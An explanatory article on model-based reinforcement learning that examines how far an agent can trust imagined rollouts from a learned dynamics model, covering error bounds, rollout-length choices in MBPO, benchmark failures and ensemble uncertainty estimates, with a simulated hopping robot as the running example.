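# When an agent should stop trusting its own long-horizon imagined rollouts

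## What is an imagined rollout, and what does trusting one involve?

An imagined rollout is a sequence of predicted states that an agent makes by feeding a learned model's predictions back into the same model. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts on some environment) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Real trials take time, and on a robot they can break things, so an agent with a model of its environment can try its actions on the model first. But the model is never quite right, and a long rollout can drift into a future that the real environment would never produce, so at some point the agent would do better to stop relying on the rollout.

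### A hopping robot and its model

Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, includes *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. Its *state* is a list of eleven numbers that describes its situation at one moment: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. An *action* is a set of three torques, one for each joint, and the agent picks a new one every 0.008 seconds. After each action, the agent receives a *reward* of one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The attempt ends if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

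A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. The agent wants a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward fifteen steps away is multiplied by 0.86. The agent then looks ahead on the order of 100 steps, which is 0.8 seconds for the hopper.

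The agent usually also learns a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. An upright hopper moving briskly forward should get a high value, and one that leans at 0.19 radians and is still tipping should get a low one. The agent can learn these values before an attempt ends. After one step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). This target uses the agent's own estimate V(s′) in place of the rewards it has not yet seen, a substitution called *bootstrapping*.

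The *dynamics model*, or world model, predicts motion. It is a learned function that takes the eleven numbers and the three torques and predicts the next eleven numbers, and often the reward as well. The agent fits it to records of what happened when the agent moved. To make a rollout, the agent starts from a state, usually one the robot has actually been in, because the model is more likely to be reliable there. The policy picks torques, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks torques for that *predicted* state, and so on. In Murphy's pseudo-code, one short function produces both real and imagined sequences, and the only difference is whether it receives the environment or the model as an argument. The two kinds of record have the same format, so any later step that should treat them differently needs extra information to tell them apart.

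The number of steps in a rollout or plan is its *horizon*, H. An agent that scores a rollout commonly adds up the predicted rewards and then bootstraps at the end:

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H} V(\hat s_H)$$

The hats mark predictions. Most of the score comes from the dynamics model when the horizon H is long and from the value function when it is short. Choosing H therefore means choosing which of the two to rely on more, and both are learned and can be wrong.

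A model that predicts single steps well can still fail over many steps because of *compounding error*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors in velocity or contact timing feed into every later prediction until the imagined motion is no longer physically possible. If the model predicts that the hopper's foot lands slightly late, the next push starts from the wrong posture, and the one after that starts from a worse one.

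An agent trusts a rollout when it lets the rollout change an action, a policy or a value estimate. It makes little sense to ask whether the whole model deserves trust, because the hopper's model may be excellent for the next ten steps of ordinary hopping and worthless one step into a backward fall. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a standard less demanding than accuracy everywhere. A model's errors should stay bounded over the horizons that planning needs, its stated uncertainty should match its actual errors, and any remaining error should not spoil the decision.

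Learned models that are partly wrong have been part of the field since Dyna, an architecture Sutton tested on a 6-by-9 maze in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). A year later, the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* described planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models". In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network, as *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The Dreamer systems then learned behaviour inside latent world models, which predict in a compressed internal representation, and DeepMind's MuZero predicted only the quantities its planning needed. DreamerV4 (2025) learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and refined its policy purely on imagined play. Large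 video generators such as DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos now serve as simulators too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that, over this history, more parts of the agent have come to use the predictions, and over longer horizons.

### Four uses of a rollout, and what a bad one damages

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into four families by what they do with the model. A wrong rollout causes a different kind of harm in each family.

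The oldest use of imagined rollouts is to generate training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines Dyna-style methods as those that generate extra experience from the learned model and run reinforcement learning on the enlarged dataset. In Sutton's original loop, each step is designated real or hypothetical before the policy chooses an action. The world returns the next state and reward for a real step, and the model returns them for a hypothetical one. Only real steps update the model, but both kinds update the value estimates and the policy by the same rule. Some of Sutton's runs used 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. At that ratio, the model's errors affect the policy far more often than the real data that contradicts them, and *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) concludes that model quality does limit methods that treat the two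 kinds of sample alike. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can keep the biases of its imagined experience even if it never uses the model after training. For example, a hopper trained in a model where its foot never slips will learn a gait suited to that floor rather than a real one.

In decision-time planning, by contrast, the agent searches over candidate torque sequences, rolls each one out in the model, and scores the results. In model predictive control, it carries out only the first action or few actions of the best sequence, observes the robot's actual state, and plans again. A bad rollout leads to one bad choice, which the agent can correct 0.008 seconds later from a fresh observation. This use still carries risk, because the bad action happens on the real robot, and replanning can't help a hopper that has tipped past the point of recovery. The planner also depends on the model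 for as long as the robot runs, and its search determines which of the model's predictions affect the robot's actions. A search for the highest score is prone to model exploitation, which means choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

A third family passes gradients through the model. Since the model is differentiable, the agent can compute how small changes to the policy's parameters would change the predicted return, and then adjust them to raise it. The model therefore has to predict correctly both where the hopper will land and how the landing would shift if the torque were slightly larger. A model can predict the states closely and still get these slopes wrong, and then the update pushes the policy the wrong way. One variant, stochastic value gradients, limits the effect of model error by computing its gradients along trajectories from the real environment,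 so only the slopes come from the model.

Finally, rollouts can supply better targets for the value function. The ordinary target, r + γV(s′), relies on the agent's own value estimate after a single step. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add several imagined steps before that estimate, so that predicted rewards replace part of it. They control for the model's uncertainty by limiting imagination to a fixed depth. A bad rollout teaches the agent a wrong value, perhaps that a certain backward lean is harmless. The policy then learns to seek out that lean, and every later calculation that bootstraps from the value function inherits the error. How much the model's quality limits these methods is less clear than for Dyna-style data, and *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* treats it as an open question.

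### Randomness and ignorance

When the hopper lands on loose gravel, the stones shift a little differently each time, so the same state and torques lead to slightly different results. With practice, the agent can learn how widely its foot's slides vary, but not how far the foot will slide next time. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove.

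Now suppose that in every recorded hop the torso stayed within 0.1 radians of upright, and the agent uses its model to predict what happens at 0.18 radians. The physics at that angle may be regular, but the model has no records from there, so its prediction is an extrapolation. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and a few dozen attempts at that angle would reduce it.

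An agent that confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty will stop some rollouts it could use and trust others it shouldn't. On the gravel, no single imagined path will match the real one, but the agent can still plan with the range of possible outcomes if the model predicts their spread correctly. If the agent stopped every rollout at the first sign of variability, it would never plan across gravel, and further practice would not help because the variability would remain. At 0.18 radians, the agent risks trusting too much, because the model may predict a single confident outcome that no evidence supports. Methods that try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty commonly have the model predict a distribution over next states, whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty, and estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several models of the same task.

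Frauenknecht and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty as a gauge of error, assuming that the model has enough capacity to represent the environment. If the model is too simple to capture how a foot meets the ground, its predictions of that contact will stay wrong however much data it receives, even though its uncertainty estimate may fall.

Whether ignorance can shrink also depends on how the agent learns. In *online* learning, the agent keeps acting in the environment. If a rollout wrongly predicts that a lean of 0.18 radians is fast and stable, the hopper tries it, falls, and adds the fall to the data used to train the next version of the model. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset with no new interaction, so the agent can't test the false prediction during training. Murphy points out that an agent that learns a model first and only then plans with it has the same weakness,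 because the policy may query the model at states for which no data exist. He suggests alternating between learning the model and learning the policy. On a physical robot, however, the fall that corrects the model may also break a leg.

### Detection, response and fallback

"When should an agent stop trusting its rollout?" runs together three problems that call for different solutions.

*Detection* is noticing that the model is unreliable. The agent cannot compare its prediction with the truth, because the imagined future has not happened and most of it never will. It needs a substitute, typically an estimate u(s, a) of the epistemic uncertainty at each state and action along the rollout. The *trusted region* is the set of states and actions where u(s, a) is below a threshold κ. The estimate comes from learned models and may be low where the error is large. The threshold may also be poorly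 chosen, since someone has to set it, and it should depend on how much harm a failure would do.

*Response* is what the agent does with the warning. It can stop the rollout (*truncation*), give the doubtful prediction less weight, or avoid the doubtful region by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward (*pessimism*). It can also act briefly, observe, and replan. An agent can even seek out uncertainty. One of Sutton's Dyna programs recorded how many time steps n had passed since it last tried each action in each state, and added a bonus proportional to √n, which made actions with uncertain consequences more attractive. That is a sensible way to learn in a maze, where a wrong turn wastes only a few steps, but it would be counterproductive for an offline agent, which can never collect the missing data. Detecting a doubtful prediction therefore doesn't determine the right response. Even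 a good warning may not change what the agent does, since a planner may flag a sequence of torques as doubtful and still choose it because the predicted reward outweighs the penalty.

The *fallback* is what the agent relies on instead of the rollout. After truncation it is usually the value function, evaluated at the last imagined state. It may also be a policy learned without a model, as in Unified RL, a method Murphy describes that uses the model-based policy only when the agent is confident that it is better. For a planner on a running robot, it may be the next observation. The fallback has to be more reliable than the rollout at the point where the rollout became doubtful. If a hopper cuts its rollout short at a lean of 0.18 radians because it lacks data there, it then relies on the value function's estimate at that same lean, and the value function may have been trained on the same data.

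## How fast do errors grow, and how long should a rollout be?

To choose between its dynamics model and its value function, an agent needs to know roughly how quickly the model's predictions get worse with each step. Theory gives worst-case estimates, some so cautious that following them literally would mean never using the model. In experiments, short rollouts have often worked anyway, though on some benchmarks even a single imagined step has stopped the agent from learning.

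### Adding up the errors

Suppose the hopper's model gets every step slightly wrong, so that for each state and action, its predicted distribution over next states differs from the environment's. One measure of the gap is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Let e be the largest gap at any state and action. With e = 0.01, the model behaves as if it were right on 99 steps out of 100 and could predict any next state on the remaining one.

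Now run the same policy in the environment and in the model from the same starting state, and let d<sub>t</sub> be the gap between the real and imagined state distributions after t steps. At the start the gap is zero. At each later step, the old gap carries over but can't widen by itself, because passing two distributions through the same transition rule never moves them further apart. The model then adds a fresh error of at most e. So

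$$d_t \le d_{t-1} + e \le t\,e$$

A gap in states becomes a gap in rewards. If no reward is larger than r<sub>max</sub> in size, the expected reward at step t can be wrong by at most 2r<sub>max</sub> times te. Write η for the policy's true expected return and η̂ for its return in the model. Discounting the reward errors and adding them up gives

$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \;\le\; 2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\, e \;=\; \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

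1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It enters twice because that many rewards count and the state error has that many steps to grow.

With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 198. But no return can exceed 100, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100. If rewards are never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the bound falls to 99. That is hardly more useful, because returns between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100 anyway.

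This result is known as the *simulation lemma*, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* credits Kearns and Singh with the first proof. It is loose because the estimate te keeps growing for ever. After 150 steps it puts the gap between the distributions at 1.5, when total variation can't be more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, repaired this by tracking what the two distributions still have in common. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−e)<sup>t</sup>, which shrinks towards zero and never goes below it. For a model that predicts rewards perfectly, with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

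$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7. A two-state example proves that the same assumptions allow no tighter bound. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 100. In the model, each step has a 0.01 probability of moving the agent permanently to a state with no reward, so an error of one per cent per step roughly halves the predicted return, to about 50.3.

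The guarantee weakens further when the agent optimizes its policy in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model may fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, or 99.5 out of a possible 100 in this case.

All of this also assumes that e bounds the model's error at every state and action, and an agent can't measure such a bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma that instead uses the model's average error on the data the agent has collected, which it can measure. This version adds a term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and both terms still grow with the square of the effective horizon.

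### When small errors shrink or grow

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a robot's foot lands at exactly 1.000 metres and the model predicts exactly 1.001, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation between them is 1, just as it would be if the prediction were off by a metre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead measures error with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is one millimetre in this example.

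Distances allow a finer question, namely what the next step does to an error that already exists. The *Lipschitz constant* K is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If Δ is the largest one-step error, the error after n steps is at most K times the error after n − 1 steps, plus a fresh Δ. Unrolling this gives

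$$\delta(n) \;\le\; \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

If a model adds an error of 0.01 at each step of a 50-step rollout, the total error depends on K. With K = 0.9, each step shrinks earlier errors and the total levels off at about 0.1. With K = 1.0, the errors add up to 0.5. With K = 1.1, the total is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the single-step error. One-step accuracy is the same in all three cases, so an agent that checks only how well its model predicts the next state can't tell them apart.

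A hopper probably passes through all three regimes. Small errors shrink during a damped swing of the leg, but an upright torso magnifies any lean, like a pole balanced on a fingertip. Foot contact is worse, because a millimetre of height can determine whether the foot touches the ground. The theorem uses one worst-case K for every state, so a single violent contact makes the bound useless for the whole rollout, including the long stretches where the model may be fine.

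Asadi and colleagues could set K to the Lipschitz constant of the model or of the environment, whichever is smaller. This suggests training the model to be smooth, and they found that limiting the Lipschitz constant of neural-network models helped. But a model much smoother than the ground contact it describes can't keep Δ small at the moment of contact.

When each step shrinks errors, the return bound also improves, because one of its two factors of 1/(1−γ) becomes 1/(1−γK), which stays modest however far ahead the agent looks. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same form. Another option is a multi-step model, which predicts the next h states at once from the current state and a whole sequence of actions, so it never takes its own output as input within those h steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that this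 mapping is harder to learn and so may be less accurate.

### The best-looking plan

So far the policy has been fixed. When an agent searches for the best plan, the choosing adds an error of its own.

Suppose 1,000 torque sequences would all earn the same real return, and the model scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. The agent picks the highest score, which is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high. This happens because the agent has selected the plan with the largest positive error, even though the model has no bias towards optimism. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in business decisions, where the chosen option disappoints on average even if every estimate was unbiased.

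The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Real plans also share errors. Two nearly identical torque sequences will get nearly identical wrong scores, so 1,000 candidates amount to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. The curse also weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, revised their simulated figures but kept the finding that expected disappointment falls as the true values differ more. If real quality varies across plans as much as the errors do, and both follow a bell curve, half of the winner's lead is real.

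In the example, selection only made the agent overestimate its return, because all the plans were equally good. Selection does more harm when the model is more reliable about some plans than others. Suppose 500 plans stay in familiar states, with prediction errors of standard deviation 0.5, and another 500 enter unfamiliar states, with errors of standard deviation 2. The best-looking familiar plan will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 6.1. The agent will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, even if those plans are no better or somewhat worse on average. Favoring plans because of the model's errors in this way is called model exploitation. Training a policy by gradient steps on imagined returns is the same kind of search, except that it doesn't list the candidates.

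Low average error on recorded data offers little protection, because the search tends to select action sequences that the model scores too highly. Longer rollouts make this worse because more error enters each score and the search has many more action sequences to choose from.

### A shorter horizon against overfitting

When an agent estimates its model from data, a policy planned with a horizon shorter than the task's true one can do better in the real task than a policy planned with the true horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A shorter horizon leaves fewer candidate policies to choose from, which reduces *overfitting*, the tendency to choose the candidate that best fits the noise.

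They shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor used for planning, but still evaluated the resulting policy with the true discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of zero maximizes only the next reward. If it knows the reward function, its best action doesn't depend on the transition model, so errors in that model can't affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition model, and planning can more easily pick one that looks good only because of the model's errors.

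Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. Ignoring later rewards costs at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{true}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) r_{\max}$$

and planning with a flawed model costs an amount that scales with 1/(1−γ)², grows with the number of policies that could be optimal, and falls with the square root of the number of samples. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the cost of short-sightedness from 0 to as much as 80, in a task where returns go up to 100. It also cuts the multiplier on the estimation error from 10,000 to 400. With plenty of data that multiplier applies to almost nothing, so the agent should look far ahead. With very little data, the shorter view may win.

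Experiments summarized in *POMRL* (2022) follow this pattern. Planning loss fell and the best horizon lengthened when the learner had more samples or better prior knowledge of the true transitions. The horizon should therefore lengthen as the agent's knowledge improves.

An agent that truncates a rollout and bootstraps still counts later rewards through the value function, whereas one that lowers γ discards the distant future. At γ = 0.95, the hopper agent looks about 20 steps ahead, or 0.16 seconds, which is too short to show whether a hop ends in a fall.

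### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tried to calculate how long a rollout should be when a value function estimates the return after it ends. Their algorithm, *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), became the standard example of learning from short rollouts. Its theory and its later problems are both relevant to choosing a rollout length.

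MBPO is a Dyna-style method built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that trains a policy and a value function on stored real experience. MBPO adds imagined experience from *branched rollouts*. The agent picks a state it has visited in the real environment, runs its current policy in the model for k steps from there, and stores the imagined transitions for training. It uses many of these short branches instead of a few long rollouts from the start of the task. An attempt at hopping lasts up to 1,000 steps, but the model never predicts more than k steps in a row.

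The theory begins with full-length rollouts. Let ε<sub>m</sub> be the model's error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and let ε<sub>π</sub> be the *policy shift*, the largest total variation between the old policy's choice of action and the new policy's. Theorem 4.1 states that the new policy's true return is at least its return in the model minus

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

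An update that improves the imagined return by more than this amount must also improve the real return. With no policy shift and a model error of 0.01, the expression gives 198. A policy shift of 0.01 raises it to 598. The maximum return is 100, so no policy can improve by that much.

Theorem 4.2 applies the same reasoning to branches of length k. After collecting terms, the possible shortfall is 2r<sub>max</sub> times

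$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

The starting states come from the old policy, so they are somewhat out of date, but they matter less with each imagined step under the new policy. Going from k steps to k + 1 therefore lowers the γ<sup>k</sup> term by γ<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>π</sub>/(1−γ). The same step adds (ε<sub>m</sub> + 2ε<sub>π</sub>)/(1−γ) to the last term. Since γ<sup>k</sup> is never more than 1, the increase is at least twice the reduction, even with a model that is perfect on its training data. Each added step therefore loosens the bound, which is tightest at k = 0, where the agent doesn't use the model.

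The problem is the 2ε<sub>π</sub> term. The proof doesn't use a measurement of the model's error under the new policy, so it assumes the worst that the change of policy could do. Janner and colleagues measured that error by training a model on one policy's data, continuing to optimize the policy, and tracking the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Models generalized to nearby behaviour better than the proof assumed.

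Theorem 4.3 therefore uses the model's error under the new policy, written ε<sub>m′</sub>. The shortfall becomes 2r<sub>max</sub> times

$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}$$

One more step still lowers the error bound by γ<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>π</sub>/(1−γ), but now raises it by only ε<sub>m′</sub>/(1−γ). Another step therefore helps as long as γ<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>π</sub> is greater than ε<sub>m′</sub>. At γ = 0.99, if the model error is half the policy shift, the best length is 69 steps, because 0.99<sup>k</sup> first drops below one half at k = 69. For the hopper, that is a little over half a second. The best length falls to 11 steps if the model error is nine tenths of the policy shift, and is again zero if the two are equal.

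These lengths deserve less confidence than their precision suggests. With a policy shift of 0.02 and a model error of 0.01, the possible shortfall is 400 at k = 0 and reaches its minimum of 338 at k = 69. Both exceed any return the agent could earn, so the theorem guarantees nothing at either length, and the length that minimizes the possible shortfall is not necessarily the one where learning works best.

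The theorem also assumes that the reward is bounded, that the policy shift is small at every state, and that ε<sub>m′</sub> bounds the model's expected error at every time step on the states that the *new* policy visits. The agent has little or no real data from those states yet, so the bound is hard to apply, as Janner and colleagues concede in their appendix. They suggest estimating the error linearly, as the error on the old data plus the policy shift times a measured slope. Under that estimate the model is worth using only if the slope is below one, whereas Theorem 4.2 in effect assumes a slope of two. The theorem also uses a single number for the model's error everywhere, so it gives the same length for a branch that starts in an ordinary hop and one that starts in a stumble.

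### Fixed lengths and schedules

In practice, Janner and colleagues set the rollout length by hand. For the four-legged Ant, Hopper and a simulated humanoid, they started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them as the model improved. Hopper's rollouts grew from 1 step to 15 between the 20,000th and 100,000th steps in the real environment. For the other three tasks, including the two-legged Walker2d, they kept rollouts at one step throughout.

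MBPO became well known because it learned from much less real data. On Ant, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time. Part of this speed might have come from training more on each piece of data, since MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step. To check, Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similar number of updates without a model, and it sped up only slightly.

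They also varied the rollout length on Hopper. The rising schedule did best, but branches fixed at one step kept much of the benefit. At 200 steps, the model's predictions were still reasonably accurate, yet the policy learned less well than with shorter branches. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The 200-step result means that checking prediction accuracy may not reveal when a rollout is too long for training a policy.

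Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. They attribute the lack of exploitation to the short branches, which give a policy few steps in which to exploit an error. That is plausible, but the experiments also used an ensemble of seven models and drew one at random for each prediction, which also makes any single model's mistakes harder to exploit.

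MBPO's success doesn't settle whether branches should lengthen during training. The case for lengthening them is that the model improves with data. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) recounts an opposite argument by Nguyen and colleagues, that branches should start long and end short. They argue that imagined experience helps most at the start, when the value function is poor and real data is scarce, and that later the real data gives better targets than the model can.

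Bhatia and colleagues compared both schedules on two small classic problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot). They also trained a second agent to adjust the rollout length during learning. It could raise the length by half, halve it, or leave it unchanged, based on the remaining budget of real steps, the policy's current return, and whether the model had been predicting returns that were too high or too low. In the table, scores nearer to zero are better.

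| Rollout length | MountainCar | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| 16 throughout | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| 32 throughout | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Falling | −166.7 | −148.0 |
| Rising | −168.0 | −144.6 |
| Rising, then falling | −165.8 | −140.5 |
| Set by the trained controller | −160.0 | −130.7 |

Neither direction clearly beats the other, with margins of about 1.4 points on MountainCar and 4 on Acrobot, and a constant length of 16 does about as well as either. The trained controller wins on both problems, but it was first trained on 2,000 complete training runs in a simplified simulation, which few people could do with a real robot. Two small problems are also weak evidence for larger ones. The controller applies one length to every branch at a given time, whereas *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chose the horizon for each state, using a learned estimate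 of how much error would build up around it.

### The same method on other benchmarks

Janner and colleagues ran their tests in OpenAI Gym. DeepMind's Control Suite simulates similar robots with the same physics engine, so a method that works in one should work in the other.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested this on the Gym and Control Suite versions of the hopper, with 30 training runs per setting. MBPO did well on the Gym version but earned no reward on the Control Suite version. Unlike the Gym hopper, the Control Suite hopper has an extra joint, a reward that always lies between 0 and 1, and attempts that continue after it falls over. A fallen hopper earns nothing until the 1,000 steps are up, so useful rewards are rare. When Voelcker and colleagues switched off early termination in the Gym version, MBPO struggled there too, while SAC did about as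 well as before. SAC also struggled on the Control Suite hopper. TD-MPC2, a planner with a latent world model, is known to do well on it, so not all learned models fail there.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO with the same settings on six Gym tasks and fifteen harder Control Suite tasks. MBPO consistently beat SAC in Gym, but it never improved on a random policy on six of the Control Suite tasks, which SAC learned from the start. Aligned Latent Models, a second Dyna-style method, showed the same difference between the two benchmarks.

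The experiments used one-step branches throughout, which in Gym had performed as well as the original longer schedules. Compounding error can't explain the collapse on the Control Suite, because the model never built on its own predictions and was already wrong at the first step. On all six Gym tasks, its error on its own training data settled well below 25% of the size of the correct answer. On the failed Control Suite tasks it settled above 25%, and for the hoppers above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything.

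Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, making every imagined step exact. MBPO learned on tasks where it had previously failed completely, but it did not beat SAC on four of six tasks. Part of the remaining problem was the heavy training schedule, which seems to reduce a network's ability to keep learning. Resetting the policy and value networks at intervals let MBPO make progress on both four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks.

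A year later, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), by the same researchers, traced the failures more specifically to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. One network predicts the next state and the reward together, and MBPO doesn't put these targets on a common scale. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, errors in the state far outweighed errors in the reward during training. The network therefore hardly learned the reward and predicted rewards near zero, even where the recorded ones were clearly positive. Since 95% of each training batch was imagined, the value function learned to assign low values to everything the humanoid did.

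The other choice was to predict the *change* in state instead of the next state. This is common practice, but in this task it made the model's predictions far more uncertain. Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly, with no other changes, let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed (one more than in the first count). Neither change was enough alone, and together they preserved the good results in Gym. It is a little surprising that a repaired model beat SAC so often when an exact one had not. The two sets of tasks only partly overlap, which may explain some of the difference.

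Predicting changes can work better than predicting whole states. Werner and Peitz (2023), in *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control*, studied a chaotic equation that describes flame fronts. Models that predicted whole states often suffered from compounding error when data was scarce, and a model that predicted changes helped cut the need for real data about ninefold. The better target depends on the system, and the bounds above can't help choose it because they take the one-step error as given.

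The repaired MBPO still failed on two tasks, both with the hopper. The Control Suite hopper has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's smooth bell-curve predictions fit such jumps badly. With the sensor removed, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tried two methods derived from MBPO that filter, penalize or reject imagined data when the model is uncertain about it. On the standing humanoid, the only task in this comparison, both methods performed about as well as a random policy until the researchers repaired the underlying model. These methods select among the model's predictions, so they help little when almost every predicted reward is wrong.

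## Does disagreement between models show where they are wrong?

An agent needs an estimate of the model's error at each state and action if it is to cut a rollout shorter after a stumble than after an ordinary hop. The usual method is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. In tests on robot data, this disagreement has ranked predictions by reliability fairly well, but it often understates the size of the errors and can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

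### Two kinds of spread

The standard design is the *probabilistic ensemble*, often made of five or seven neural networks. Each network takes the current state and action and predicts a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², for each number in the next state. The networks start from different random weights. Each may also train on its own resampled version of the data, in which some records appear more than once and others are missing.

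A network learns by minimizing

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where y is the recorded outcome. A wider curve softens the penalty for missing y, but the second term charges for the width. The network does best when σ² equals its average squared error in situations of that kind. It therefore learns a wide curve for landings on gravel and a narrow one for smooth swings of the leg.

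With N networks, the total variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

Here μ̄ is the average of the N means. The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict the hopper's forward speed at the next step. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of their predicted means.

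| Case | Predicted speeds (m/s) | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hop | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar lean | 0.2, 1.9, 1.1, −0.4, 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shared error (true speed 2.0) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If every network also predicts a variance of 0.25, the total variance is 0.254 for the familiar hop and 1.222 for the unfamiliar lean. Disagreement accounts for less than 2% of the first total and about 80% of the second. An agent that used only the mean would treat the two predictions alike.

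In the third case the spread is zero, yet the prediction is wrong by 1 m/s. This can happen because the average squared error of the networks' predicted means equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. The variance is therefore a lower bound on the average squared error, but it doesn't limit how large that error can be. In the unfamiliar case, the networks' root-mean-square error must be at least 0.99 m/s, whatever the true speed is.

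### When networks agree on a mistake

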